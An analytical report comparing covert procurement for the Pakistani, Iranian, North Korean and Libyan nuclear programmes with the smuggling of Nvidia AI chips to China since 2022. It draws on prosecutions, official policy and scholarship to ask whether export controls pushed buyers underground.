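In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against five men linked to Business World, a front company in Rawalpindi. Prosecutors alleged that between 2014 and 2019 the men had arranged 38 exports from 29 American companies to two Pakistani state bodies, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, while hiding the real customers. The accused lived in Pakistan, Canada, Hong Kong and Britain, and none was in American custody. In 2022 an American court sentenced Obaidullah Syed, a Chicago-area businessman, to a year and a day in prison for illegally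 exporting computer equipment to the same commission. He had told suppliers that some of it was for universities.

Both state bodies were already on the Entity List, an American list of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain goods without a licence. The US government added more companies in November 2021 and March 2025 for helping Pakistan's nuclear or missile work. Exporters can watch for the listed names, but buyers can respond by registering new companies, which officials must then find.

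The reforms of 2004 were poorly suited to stopping this trade. Resolution 1540 mainly addresses private actors, and Pakistan's export law governs what leaves the country. The Additional Protocol does little about a state outside the NPT that openly has nuclear weapons. Of the four measures, only the catch-all clause applies directly to a foreign company selling Pakistan an unlisted item. American prosecutors made some of the buying riskier, but if the Business World charges are accurate, the buyers continued for five years with methods S.A. Butt would have recognized in 1975. NDTV cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimate that Pakistan now has about 170 warheads.

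A seven-member IAEA team carried out the agency's first review of nuclear security in Pakistan from 28 September to 9 October 2026. It found "a robust nuclear security regime" and made recommendations. The team looked at physical protection, which guards nuclear material and sites against theft and sabotage, and visited a closed power reactor in Karachi. It did not visit weapons facilities or review procurement or export controls. The finding gives some reassurance that a thief could not easily take material from the civilian site the team saw, but it provides no evidence about whether someone like Khan could send centrifuges abroad again or about what Pakistan's agents are buying.

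### The end of the complete-plant business

No private seller is known to have offered a government a complete enrichment plant since Khan's network was exposed. The new rules may have discouraged successors, but most of the rules took effect after intelligence officers and police had broken up the network. Its members could hardly resume the business once their names were in newspapers and court files, even if their sentences were short. Few customers remained, either. Libya had given up its nuclear weapons programme, while Iran and North Korea were learning to make centrifuges themselves and needed only certain materials and parts.

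Those smaller purchases have continued, as have Pakistan's. They are harder to stop than the Libyan order was, because a government that buys magnets or special steel for its own engineers does not need a Malaysian factory or a million parts. It can also protect its agents from arrest as long as they stay in the country.

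## Did export controls push the programmes underground?

The claim that export controls pushed these programmes underground has three parts: that the controls caused the secrecy, that secrecy made the buying harder to detect, and that the outcome was worse than it would have been without controls. Each could be true without the others. A government might hide its purchases for reasons of its own, for example, and still leave a trail that intelligence officers can follow. The four cases compare as follows:

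| | Pakistan | Iran | North Korea | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open supply refused | French reprocessing plant, 1978 | Reactors, mid-1980s and 1992; Chinese conversion plant, 1997 | No known open request for enrichment equipment | Uranium conversion plant, early 1980s |
| Other reasons to hide | Secret decision to seek a bomb; later, American aid at risk | Treaty duties; war with Iraq; probably a weapons option | Promises of 1992 and 1994; fear of attack | Treaty duties; a weapons aim by the mid-1980s |
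| Start of covert buying | 1975 | 1987 for centrifuges | Reportedly 1997 for centrifuge parts, after a furnace in 1987 | Early 1980s for a foreign expert's help; 1991 for Khan's goods |
| Delay | Two years, by an American agency's unconfirmed estimate | Unknown; 12 years from first drawings to first test with uranium | Unknown | No finished plant after two decades |
| How outsiders found out | Orders for inverters, 1977–78 | Dissidents in 2002, then inspectors | Purchases of materials, 2001–02; its own display of a plant, 2010 | Spies inside Khan's network by 2000; Libya's disclosures, 2003 |

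### Did the controls cause the secrecy?

Pakistan is the clearest test, because its agents disguised the purpose of goods that no shared control list covered. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Richard Cleary of the American Enterprise Institute presents enrichment as a new path that Pakistan opened during the Carter administration, around the time it lost the French plant. But Pakistan's covert buying was under way well before Carter took office, so losing the plant can at most have made enrichment more important.

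Treaty duties cannot explain the secrecy of all four governments either, because Pakistan never joined the NPT and hid its plant anyway. Iran and Libya were members and could own a centrifuge plant if they declared it and accepted safeguards, so the treaty gave them no reason to hide a civilian plant but a strong reason to hide one intended for weapons. An interest in nuclear weapons is the motive that best fits all four governments, although Iran denies having had that interest.

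Fear of attack is harder to assess, because governments seldom announce it. Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear policy, argues in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?* that air strikes and sabotage can lead a government to move its programme deeper underground. Iran may have acted on that fear before it was bombed, if diplomats are right that its uninspected enrichment plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan.

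A government's choice to hide may also depend on its chances of avoiding detection. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging, hiding and sprinting. A government that hedges builds skills under a legal civilian programme and puts off deciding on weapons, while one that sprints builds a bomb openly and as fast as it can. Hiding appeals to a government that thinks it can escape detection until it has an arsenal. On this account, secrecy depends more on inspectors and intelligence agencies than on sellers. Until the 1990s inspectors mostly checked declared material, so a government that wanted a bomb had good reason to hide even if suppliers were willing to sell.

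The argument that export controls pushed nuclear programmes underground fits Iran best, at least for its purchases from Khan. After its open requests failed, Iran could not have searched publicly for enrichment equipment without revealing to American diplomats which suppliers to approach next, so even a purely civilian programme might have kept its purchases quiet. The argument does not explain why Iran also hid experiments.

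Controls had a clearer effect on how these governments bought. In *Atomic Backfires*, edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics, Daniel Salisbury writes about the unintended consequences of supply controls. According to Herzog's summary, controls can encourage a government to make goods at home, improve its illicit buying and turn to less scrupulous sellers. All three happened. Pakistan copied inverters after Britain banned their export, and its agents later ordered plain steel bars when controls covered the finished tubes. Iran turned to Khan, and Khan's associates turned to a factory in Malaysia. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that officials keep falling behind because they design controls without asking what makes traffickers adapt.

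There is good evidence that export controls changed what the buyers ordered, who sold it and where it was made. But most of the secrecy had begun before the controls or had other causes.

### Was hidden buying harder to detect?

Hidden purchases were certainly harder to detect than orders in a government's own name would have been. British officials noticed Pakistan's inverter orders about two years after the first known approach to a seller. The earliest known British assessment linking Khan to a Libyan order came nine years after his first delivery to Libya.

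Closing the open route could also mislead the analysts watching it. After France withdrew from the reprocessing deal, American intelligence thought the odds of any Pakistani explosives programme would "sharply diminish", according to Cleary. The analysts were following the reprocessing plant they had worked to stop, but Khan's laboratory had reportedly enriched its first uranium a few weeks before France's decision.

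But a covert buyer has to trust many people. Khan's customers depended on middlemen, workshops, freight agents and ships' crews, and any of them might talk or attract attention. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, adds in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the customers' machines used the same parts. Once officials knew what those parts looked like, an order in one country could alert them to a programme in another. The discovery of the network exposed both Pakistan's programme and parts of its customers' plans at once. Montgomery also says this knowledge helped later sabotage in Iran, including the Stuxnet computer virus.

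A suspicious order can suggest a centrifuge programme but cannot prove one. North Korea bought aluminium tubes whose dimensions suggested centrifuges, and samples it later gave the American government supported that suspicion because they carried traces of highly enriched uranium. Before the invasion of 2003, American officials cited Iraq's aluminium tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme, but the tubes were for rocket motors.

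Governments also do not always act on what they detect. Henry Sokolski writes in his introduction that the United States "sat on intelligence" about Khan and acted very late on what it knew about North Korean enrichment. In Khan's case, the intelligence agencies had noticed the trade but had reasons to wait.

The discoveries also improved later monitoring. Allison and Herzog describe detection as advancing in bursts after crises. Iraq's hidden programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network encouraged analysts to combine trade, shipping and business records. Officials dealing with a similar buyer today would already have studied Khan's methods.

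Whether export controls made the programmes harder to detect therefore depends on what covert imports are compared with. Covert imports are harder to see than open ones, but they probably leave more evidence than a plant built at home from local materials. Controls made detection harder if they mainly replaced open orders with covert ones, but may have made it easier if they kept governments dependent on foreign middlemen.

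### Kemp's study of twenty countries

Supplier controls rest on the assumption that most governments cannot build an enrichment plant without imported equipment. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Scott Kemp (2014) argues that this stopped being true some time ago. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, using formerly secret American and British government studies. MIT News' *3 Questions* puts the number of programmes at 21 and reports that the research also included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

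He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or goods that suppliers could control. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Jenkins was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, when the agency was investigating Khan's customers. Nextgov's *Expert* reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". The two numbers may measure different things, since a country can work alone and still spend heavily.

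Kemp argues that basic centrifuges have not become any harder to make, while ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere. He says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The NSG's dual-use list came into force in 1993. If Kemp is right, that was after the period when it could have done most to keep these machines out of reach.

He does not want governments to abolish the controls. He accepts that they make the work harder by forcing engineers to develop parts themselves and spend time correcting faults. Controls can also limit access to high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. He says one remaining difficulty is running a research and development programme. Libya failed at this, and Iraq possibly did too. In such countries, a shortage of imported technology can add to the government's own weaknesses.

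The countries in the study may not be a good guide to the ones that worry inspectors. Kemp's examples of independent development include Italy and Sweden, which both had advanced industries. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* looks at Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and says that none of them could make centrifuges unaided, so they concentrated on illicit or questionable foreign purchases.

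However, these governments may have bought abroad because it looked quicker, rather than because they could not have succeeded alone. Montgomery thinks they wanted shortcuts and lacked confidence in their own industries. Kemp's evidence shows that many states can build a basic centrifuge, but it is weaker on whether a poor, isolated or badly run government could do so in secret and then make thousands of machines work together.

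### What buyers could not buy

Critics of Kemp can point to Libya, which had drawings, money, foreign suppliers and crates of components but never completed an enrichment plant. Montgomery offers a general explanation for such failures. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages, and a sale completes only the first, in which a new user gains access to the technology. The user then has to put it into production and fit it into an existing programme, while other governments react and try to contain the effects.

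Tacit knowledge matters most when the user tries to put the technology into production. The plans Khan took from the Netherlands were incomplete and partly inaccurate, and according to Montgomery they did not include the reasons for the designers' choice of materials, dimensions and tolerances. Without those reasons, an engineer has trouble judging whether a local substitute will do. When a complicated machine then fails, a workshop where nobody has seen a good one run will struggle to tell whether the fault is in the plans, the material or the workmanship.

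The countries that most need help are often the least able to use it. To use imported technology, a country needs skilled machinists, suitable metals and competent managers. Khan complained that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had a motive to blame them, since he had sold them defective parts, but the Libyan official who turned down his offer in 1984 had said much the same about Libya. Montgomery cites a count of at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 and describes their success as limited.

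Khan's designs may have slowed Pakistan down. The country had been planning a simpler centrifuge of its own, and adopting Khan's plans meant changing the whole enrichment project. Montgomery quotes an estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simpler machines that countries developed themselves.

That estimate comes from Kemp. Montgomery takes it as a sign that the spread of Khan's technology did less harm than people feared, while for Kemp it suggests that a government can do better by developing the technology at home. The average may make home development look better than it is if it leaves out projects that never produced a machine, such as Libya's own attempt in the 1980s.

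Tacit knowledge therefore explains well why purchases disappointed their buyers, but it only partly answers Kemp. People acquire it by doing the work, so engineers who design a modest machine themselves learn things that a buyer of finished parts does not. Iran's engineers seem to have learned this way, over years of making and repairing centrifuges. Libya's did not, and Kemp already treats Libya as an exception because of its weak institutions.

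Montgomery adds that Libya may have lacked a firm purpose and may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. The order for 10,000 centrifuges makes this doubtful as a full explanation, because a government that only wanted a bargaining chip could have bought a far smaller and cheaper programme.

Allison and Herzog doubt that the need for tacit knowledge will limit proliferation as much in future. They argue that general-purpose AI models could supply some of the expertise that weapons programmes used to gain through practice, and that commercial use will give most countries people who know how to use these models. This is a forecast and has no bearing on why Libya failed. Even with better advice, a programme would need materials, machine tools and people to operate them.

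### Would strict controls favour home-built plants?

Kemp finds that controls encourage governments to develop centrifuges at home, and that a small home-built plant is very difficult to detect. A stricter regime might therefore reduce the number of programmes but make the remaining ones harder to find.

North Korea is the closest thing to a test of whether export controls pushed programmes underground. By 2010 its officials claimed to make every centrifuge component at home, and when they showed Siegfried Hecker their centrifuge hall, its size surprised him. One would expect such a surprise if domestic production had removed the trail of foreign purchases. But North Korea had begun with imported sample machines and materials, and nobody outside the country knows whether it still needs foreign supplies.

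Home production leaves other traces. Montgomery says analysts probably found the Kangson plant from the heat it gave off. Iran was making centrifuge components in its own workshops when a dissident group revealed Natanz. A programme that employs more people at home has more potential informants, although an informant in North Korea takes a far greater risk than a freight agent in Dubai.

A programme that builds its own components may also have to import goods from earlier in the production chain. Iran's contractor could change the design of a rotor to suit local materials, but he still looked abroad for magnets. Montgomery expects 3D printing to have a similar effect. A government that printed its components would no longer order tubes, but unless it could make the special steel powders itself, orders for those would become the new warning sign. Such goods have more civilian uses, so officials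 would have to find the dangerous orders among a larger number of ordinary ones.

Allison and Herzog score governments' ability to conceal a programme, *P*, and the outside world's ability to detect it, *D*. The balance at any time is *P* − *D*. They assume scores of 20 and 50 today, a balance of −30, so detection has the advantage. In their simulations, the ability to conceal grows quickly as technology spreads, while detection improves in steps, so the advantage can change sides. They say the model is not meant to predict anything, but it shows why one successful discovery is poor evidence about the next programme, since both scores may have changed in between.

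The four cases support a limited version of the corollary. As Iran and North Korea learned to make more parts themselves, suppliers and customs officers had fewer chances to notice their programmes. But none of the four cases involves a plant built entirely from domestic parts, and a secret plant that was never discovered would not appear in the record. Export controls also cannot be the only reason for moving production home, because war, bankruptcy and sabotage can also disrupt a supply of foreign parts.

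### Working on motives

Kemp concludes that governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons other countries want nuclear weapons. If a country wants them out of fear, this means reducing the threat it faces. If it wants them for status, he suggests strengthening the norm against the weapons so that a leader who seeks them earns contempt instead of admiration. He points out that most countries able to build centrifuges have stopped short of a bomb, and attributes this largely to the economic and security ties that building one would put at risk.

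He offers chemical weapons as a precedent, because the few dictators who built them became outcasts and lost power. Libya counts against this. Western governments welcomed Qaddafi back after he promised in 2003 to give up his chemical weapons, but he kept a hidden stock of mustard agent.

The United States had a chance to address Pakistan's motives in the 1970s. According to Cleary, Pakistan responded to India's nuclear test by asking for an American security guarantee and permission to buy weapons. The Ford administration lifted its arms embargo in February 1975 but refused the guarantee, and Pakistan received few weapons. In July 1976 Henry Kissinger told colleagues, "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia." The next month the administration offered Pakistan 100 A-7 fighter aircraft if it would give up reprocessing, but Bhutto kept the French contract.

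This was a half-hearted attempt, so its failure is weak evidence of what a stronger one might have achieved. South Korea also planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, but dropped it when the United States put their whole security relationship in question. But South Korea relied on American protection more than Pakistan ever did, and the United States had no comparable leverage over Libya or North Korea.

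Cleary finds that measures against supply can gain time but cannot replace a political solution. Pakistan's case supports both findings. The diplomatic campaign against Pakistan's purchases gave American officials a few more years to offer incentives or make threats, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan they needed the country for other purposes. Kemp's preferred policy would have faced the same competing interests.

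### Did the controls make the outcome worse?

The best argument that export controls pushed the programmes underground is that Khan's network might not have existed without them. Pakistan created a covert buying organisation because nobody would sell it an enrichment plant free of inspection, and members of that organisation later supplied three other governments.

But without controls, Iran and Libya could also have ordered from the original manufacturers, which could have delivered sound rotors, replaced faulty parts and sent engineers to install the machines. Open sales would probably have served both countries at least as well as Khan did.

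Export controls delayed some programmes, but the delay is difficult to measure. France's refusal left the Chashma reprocessing plant unfinished for decades because Pakistan needed a large, specialised plant from a single seller. The effect on centrifuge parts is much less certain, because Pakistan could order them separately and learn to copy them. *Beyond Nonproliferation* argues that the traditional tools have little effect on newer suppliers such as China and North Korea, though they may slow a weapons programme, raise its cost or stigmatise it.

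Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a nonproliferation success overall, because the designs caused buyers so much trouble and gave their enemies so many clues. This is reasonable for Libya but much less convincing for Pakistan, which had enough enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s at the latest, or for North Korea. He rightly notes that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not make it happen sooner. But he also accepts that the P-2 design helped enlarge the country's stockpile, and North Korea is still building enrichment halls.

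Albright and Hinderstein thought Iran probably could not have mastered centrifuges without the network, so they would disagree with both Kemp and Montgomery. Deciding who is right would require knowing what Iranian engineers would have done from 1987 without drawings, which the interviews and surviving papers cannot show.

There is also no period without restrictions to compare against, because the United States began trying to keep centrifuges secret in 1960, before any of the four programmes started. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, knew that secrecy might fail but thought it "worth trying", according to the National Security Archive. A State Department adviser warned that countries could use an unclassified centrifuge process "either openly or secretly". So at least one official already thought that governments might hide their plants even if the technology was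 freely available.

The largest unknown is how export controls affected governments that never started a weapons programme. Some may have decided against one because of the cost of building centrifuges without foreign help, or the risk of being caught buying them. Others may never have wanted a bomb. The two groups would look the same today, because neither would have left shipments to trace or a plant for inspectors to find.

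## Covert purchases of AI chips since 2022

AI chips are specialised processors, mostly sold in servers, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Unlike centrifuges, they were largely unrestricted until the autumn of 2022, and most Chinese companies could order the best ones openly from Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market. The United States then began to require export licences. In 2025 and 2026, US prosecutors charged at least 16 people with sending Nvidia chips to China without a licence or conspiring to do so.

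### What the controls cover

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control exports of advanced chips, and of computers containing them, to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS special agent, describes the aim as restricting China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for surveillance. Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that fell outside the rule. A revision that took effect on 17 November 2023 extended the controls to those chips.

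Under the rules, an exporter needs a licence for a chip if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more, or if it is 1,600 or more and the chip also has a performance density of at least 5.92. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip, and the density test covers small chips that a buyer could combine.

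AI chips are dual-use goods like the pumps and steel tubes that Pakistan bought in the 1970s, but governments put the chips on a control list before most of the known smuggling began. Whether an exporter needs a licence still depends largely on the destination. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that servers that needed a licence for China could go to Malaysia or Singapore without one. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

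US policy on chip sales to China changed several times that year. In April the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 revision, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS would review licence applications case by case for chips up to roughly the H200's performance, which excluded Nvidia's newer and more powerful B200. The chips had to pass independent testing in the United States, and sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

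On the day Trump announced that he would allow licensed sales of H200s to China, prosecutors publicized a guilty plea for smuggling them. CyberScoop noted that the Justice Department was still prosecuting people for selling the same technologies to China. The two policies were legally consistent because unlicensed sales remained a crime, but officials could no longer argue that an H200 was too dangerous for any Chinese buyer to have.

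### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, based near Houston, pleaded guilty in an AI chip smuggling case. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. KEDT (2025) reported that the local US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" and said more than $50 million from China had funded the purchases. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing due in February 2026.

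Fox's statement describes how agents uncovered part of the network. It does not name Hsu, but it describes a Houston company with the same dates of activity and goods. A purchase the company made in March 2025 went to a New York warehouse run by an American logistics firm. In May a representative of the firm told agents that a Chinese company was sending it pallets to store, usually without a description of the contents. "Engineers" then came to open and test the goods. Fourteen pallets were already waiting at a second warehouse in New Jersey, and another 26 were on their way.

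On 12 May an undercover agent who spoke Mandarin watched two of the engineers cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. One of them told him the relabelling was for "export purposes". Agents removed the goods the next day. The people waiting for the shipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it and offered him $1 million to return it.

The buyers wanted the goods inspected before they paid. Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, arranged for six inspectors and agreed to keep them from mentioning China. The money arrived on 27 May. Three lorries came for the goods the next morning, but BIS agents formally detained the goods, which were worth about $30.3 million and included 91 boards carrying eight H200 chips each. A member of the group's chat then told the others to delete everyone.

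Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate the export control law, and Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, with conspiring to smuggle goods. Unlike Hsu's admissions, the charges against Yuan and Gong are allegations.

Officials would have learned little from the export records alone. The records described earlier shipments as adapters that needed no licence and were bound for a freight facility near Toronto airport. They listed the exporter as a Colorado company, but its address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. Agents made progress because the network relied on an outside logistics firm whose representative could describe what was in the boxes. Khan's associates also risked exposure by outsiders whenever they hired a workshop or a shipping agent.

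### Dummy servers for the inspectors

The largest case involves servers from an American manufacturer that the Justice Department does not name. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

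According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and presented itself as the end user. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan. The Southeast Asian company then allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

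Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of the $2.5 billion in goods went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not given a total for the whole scheme, although news reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as diverted. The total may be much higher than $510 million, since prosecutors also refer to "massive quantities" over the whole scheme.

In this case the manufacturer did audit the stock of the stated end user, the Southeast Asian company, in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected it later. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and the conspirators had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the replicas. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators first learned of the scheme.

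Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over chip inspectors because enriched uranium leaves particles behind, as it did at the Kalaye workshop in Tehran. Servers leave no such traces, so a chip inspector has to find the machine itself and check that it is genuine.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. His plea makes the prosecutors' account of the scheme much more credible, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that Liaw has not pleaded guilty, that Chang has not appeared in court and that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three men and said after an independent review that its current senior managers had not known about the scheme.

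### Earthmade and the smaller cases

In the newest American case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the Los Angeles area, on 1 October 2026. He is charged with conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Lui told suppliers his servers were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies there to send them on to China. An FBI official said the Chinese government was the customer.

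One order in the indictment was for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The indictment also cites bank records showing that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. Shipping companies do not normally pay for the goods they carry, so these payments should have looked odd.

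Investigators noticed a similar mismatch between buyers and destinations at ALX Solutions, a small Californian company whose two operators they arrested in August 2025. It had sent more than 20 shipments to logistics firms in Malaysia and Singapore, according to TRT World's *US arrest two Chinese nationals over AI chip exports*, but companies in Hong Kong and mainland China had paid it. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* values the chips at tens of millions of dollars.

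Other cases involve smaller sums. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over exports through a supposed estate agency in Tampa, Florida, that a US attorney called "a complete front" (FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*). It allegedly sent 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The US Department of Justice has accused three people of seeking chips worth millions of dollars for shipment through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Taiwan has also brought a case, indicting nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

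Few of these cases have reached sentencing. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a man to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. Obaidullah Syed received the same term in 2022 for supplying Pakistan's atomic energy commission. The maximum sentence for violating the export control law is 20 years.

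### How many chips reached China?

Nobody has an exact count of the AI chips smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist had to infer the number largely from public reports about sellers and shipments.

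The Financial Times concluded in July 2025, from sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government tightened controls that April. The total may be higher, because reporters can count only the deals they find.

Court cases provide a rough check on both. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up four of the American cases and reaches about $974 million. The sum combines different kinds of amounts, such as attempted exports in Houston and wire payments in Tampa, and leaves out ALX. At about $281,000 a server, the price in Earthmade's H100 order, $974 million would buy about 3,500 servers, or about 28,000 chips at the usual eight per server. The actual number is probably lower because servers with newer chips cost more.

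Those 28,000 chips are spread over about three years. If the median of 140,000 for 2024 alone is roughly right, prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade. The bottom of the range, 10,000, looks too low. At the same price per chip, Earthmade's $176 million in 2024 would represent about 5,000 chips, half that number, from one company that investigators caught. The alleged diversion of $510 million in a few weeks of 2025 also makes the Financial Times figure easy to believe, although the newspaper may have counted some of the same servers.

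In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. If the indictment is correct, one of the largest known diversions was happening at about that time.

### Lawful ways to get computing power

Chinese developers have also rented computing power. The controls apply mainly to moving chips, so a Chinese company could generally use restricted chips in a data centre abroad, as long as the operator did not know of a military or weapons purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department control such remote access.

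Chinese developers could also buy whatever chips the export rules allowed at the time. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had sold lawfully in China until the 2023 revision of the rules. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of the weaker H20 in the quarter ending in April 2025. That is more than four times the value Dennis finds in the four prosecutions, which cover a much longer period.

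Chinese-made chips are another substitute. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and the figure does not measure how well the chips perform. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese officials argue that the controls have strengthened their domestic industry. If they are right, the controls have shifted China from buying chips abroad towards making them at home, as happened with Pakistan's inverters.

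These alternatives also help explain who smuggles. A company that can rent servers in Malaysia or use an H20 has less reason to risk a covert purchase. Those who still buy covertly presumably want stronger chips than they can get legally or want the chips under their own control in China, and a military customer might want both.

The order of events supports displacement far better here than it did for Pakistan. Chinese companies bought chips openly while they could, and Nvidia designed new products for them after the first rule. The alleged ALX exports started in October 2022, the month the controls began. That timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same sales would have been legal a month earlier and could not have been prosecuted. But ordinary Chinese technology companies had no bomb programme to conceal and little other reason to disguise their orders. The controls are the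 most likely reason these companies hid their purchases, though a Chinese weapons laboratory might have hidden its orders anyway.

### The same methods as the nuclear buyers

The methods in the chip cases resemble those used by Khan's suppliers. Several of the examples below are still only allegations.

| Method | Nuclear purchases | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate country | Centrifuge parts for Libya through Dubai | Servers through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan |
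| Front company | Multinational Inc., for Khan's laboratory | A Tampa estate agency; Hao Global |
| False end user | A South African hospital, for electrical switches | A company in Southeast Asia, for $2.5 billion of servers |
| False description | "Used machine parts" on the BBC China | "Adapters" |
| Help from inside a supplier | Khan at FDO, the Dutch laboratory | A co-founder and a manager of a server maker |

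Nobody has shown that chip smugglers learned from nuclear ones. Both have used front companies and false papers, but so have smugglers of many other goods, because these are the obvious ways to get around a licence that depends on the buyer and the destination.

Khan copied centrifuge designs, which let Pakistan make its own centrifuges. Liaw and Chang are accused of helping to sell finished servers, and a buyer who wants more servers has to purchase them. None of these chip cases involves the sale of a complete method for making advanced chips, which would be the closest equivalent to what Khan offered Libya.

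No one has shown that a single seller has supplied several governments. The Justice Department says that Hsu's chips went to China, Hong Kong and unnamed "other destinations", but every large case centres on Chinese customers. The sellers appear to be separate businesses serving the same demand, although the Houston case shows that some of them shared warehouses and shippers. The Chinese government's role is also unclear. Prosecutors name it as a customer only in the Earthmade case, and they have not yet proved that charge. Buying smuggled servers would not by itself show that the government organised the smuggling.

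## What the nuclear record suggests about AI chips

The nuclear cases are more useful for learning how buyers responded when governments closed a route, and how officials caught them. Nuclear and chip smugglers share some methods, but that is little help in predicting how well chip controls will work.

### Substitutes for the listed item

Pakistan's engineers copied inverters after Britain banned exporting them, and its agents ordered steel bars when controls covered finished tubes. Chip buyers have fewer such options. A machine shop can turn a bar into a tube, but making an advanced chip requires a fabrication plant that costs billions of dollars and that very few companies know how to run.

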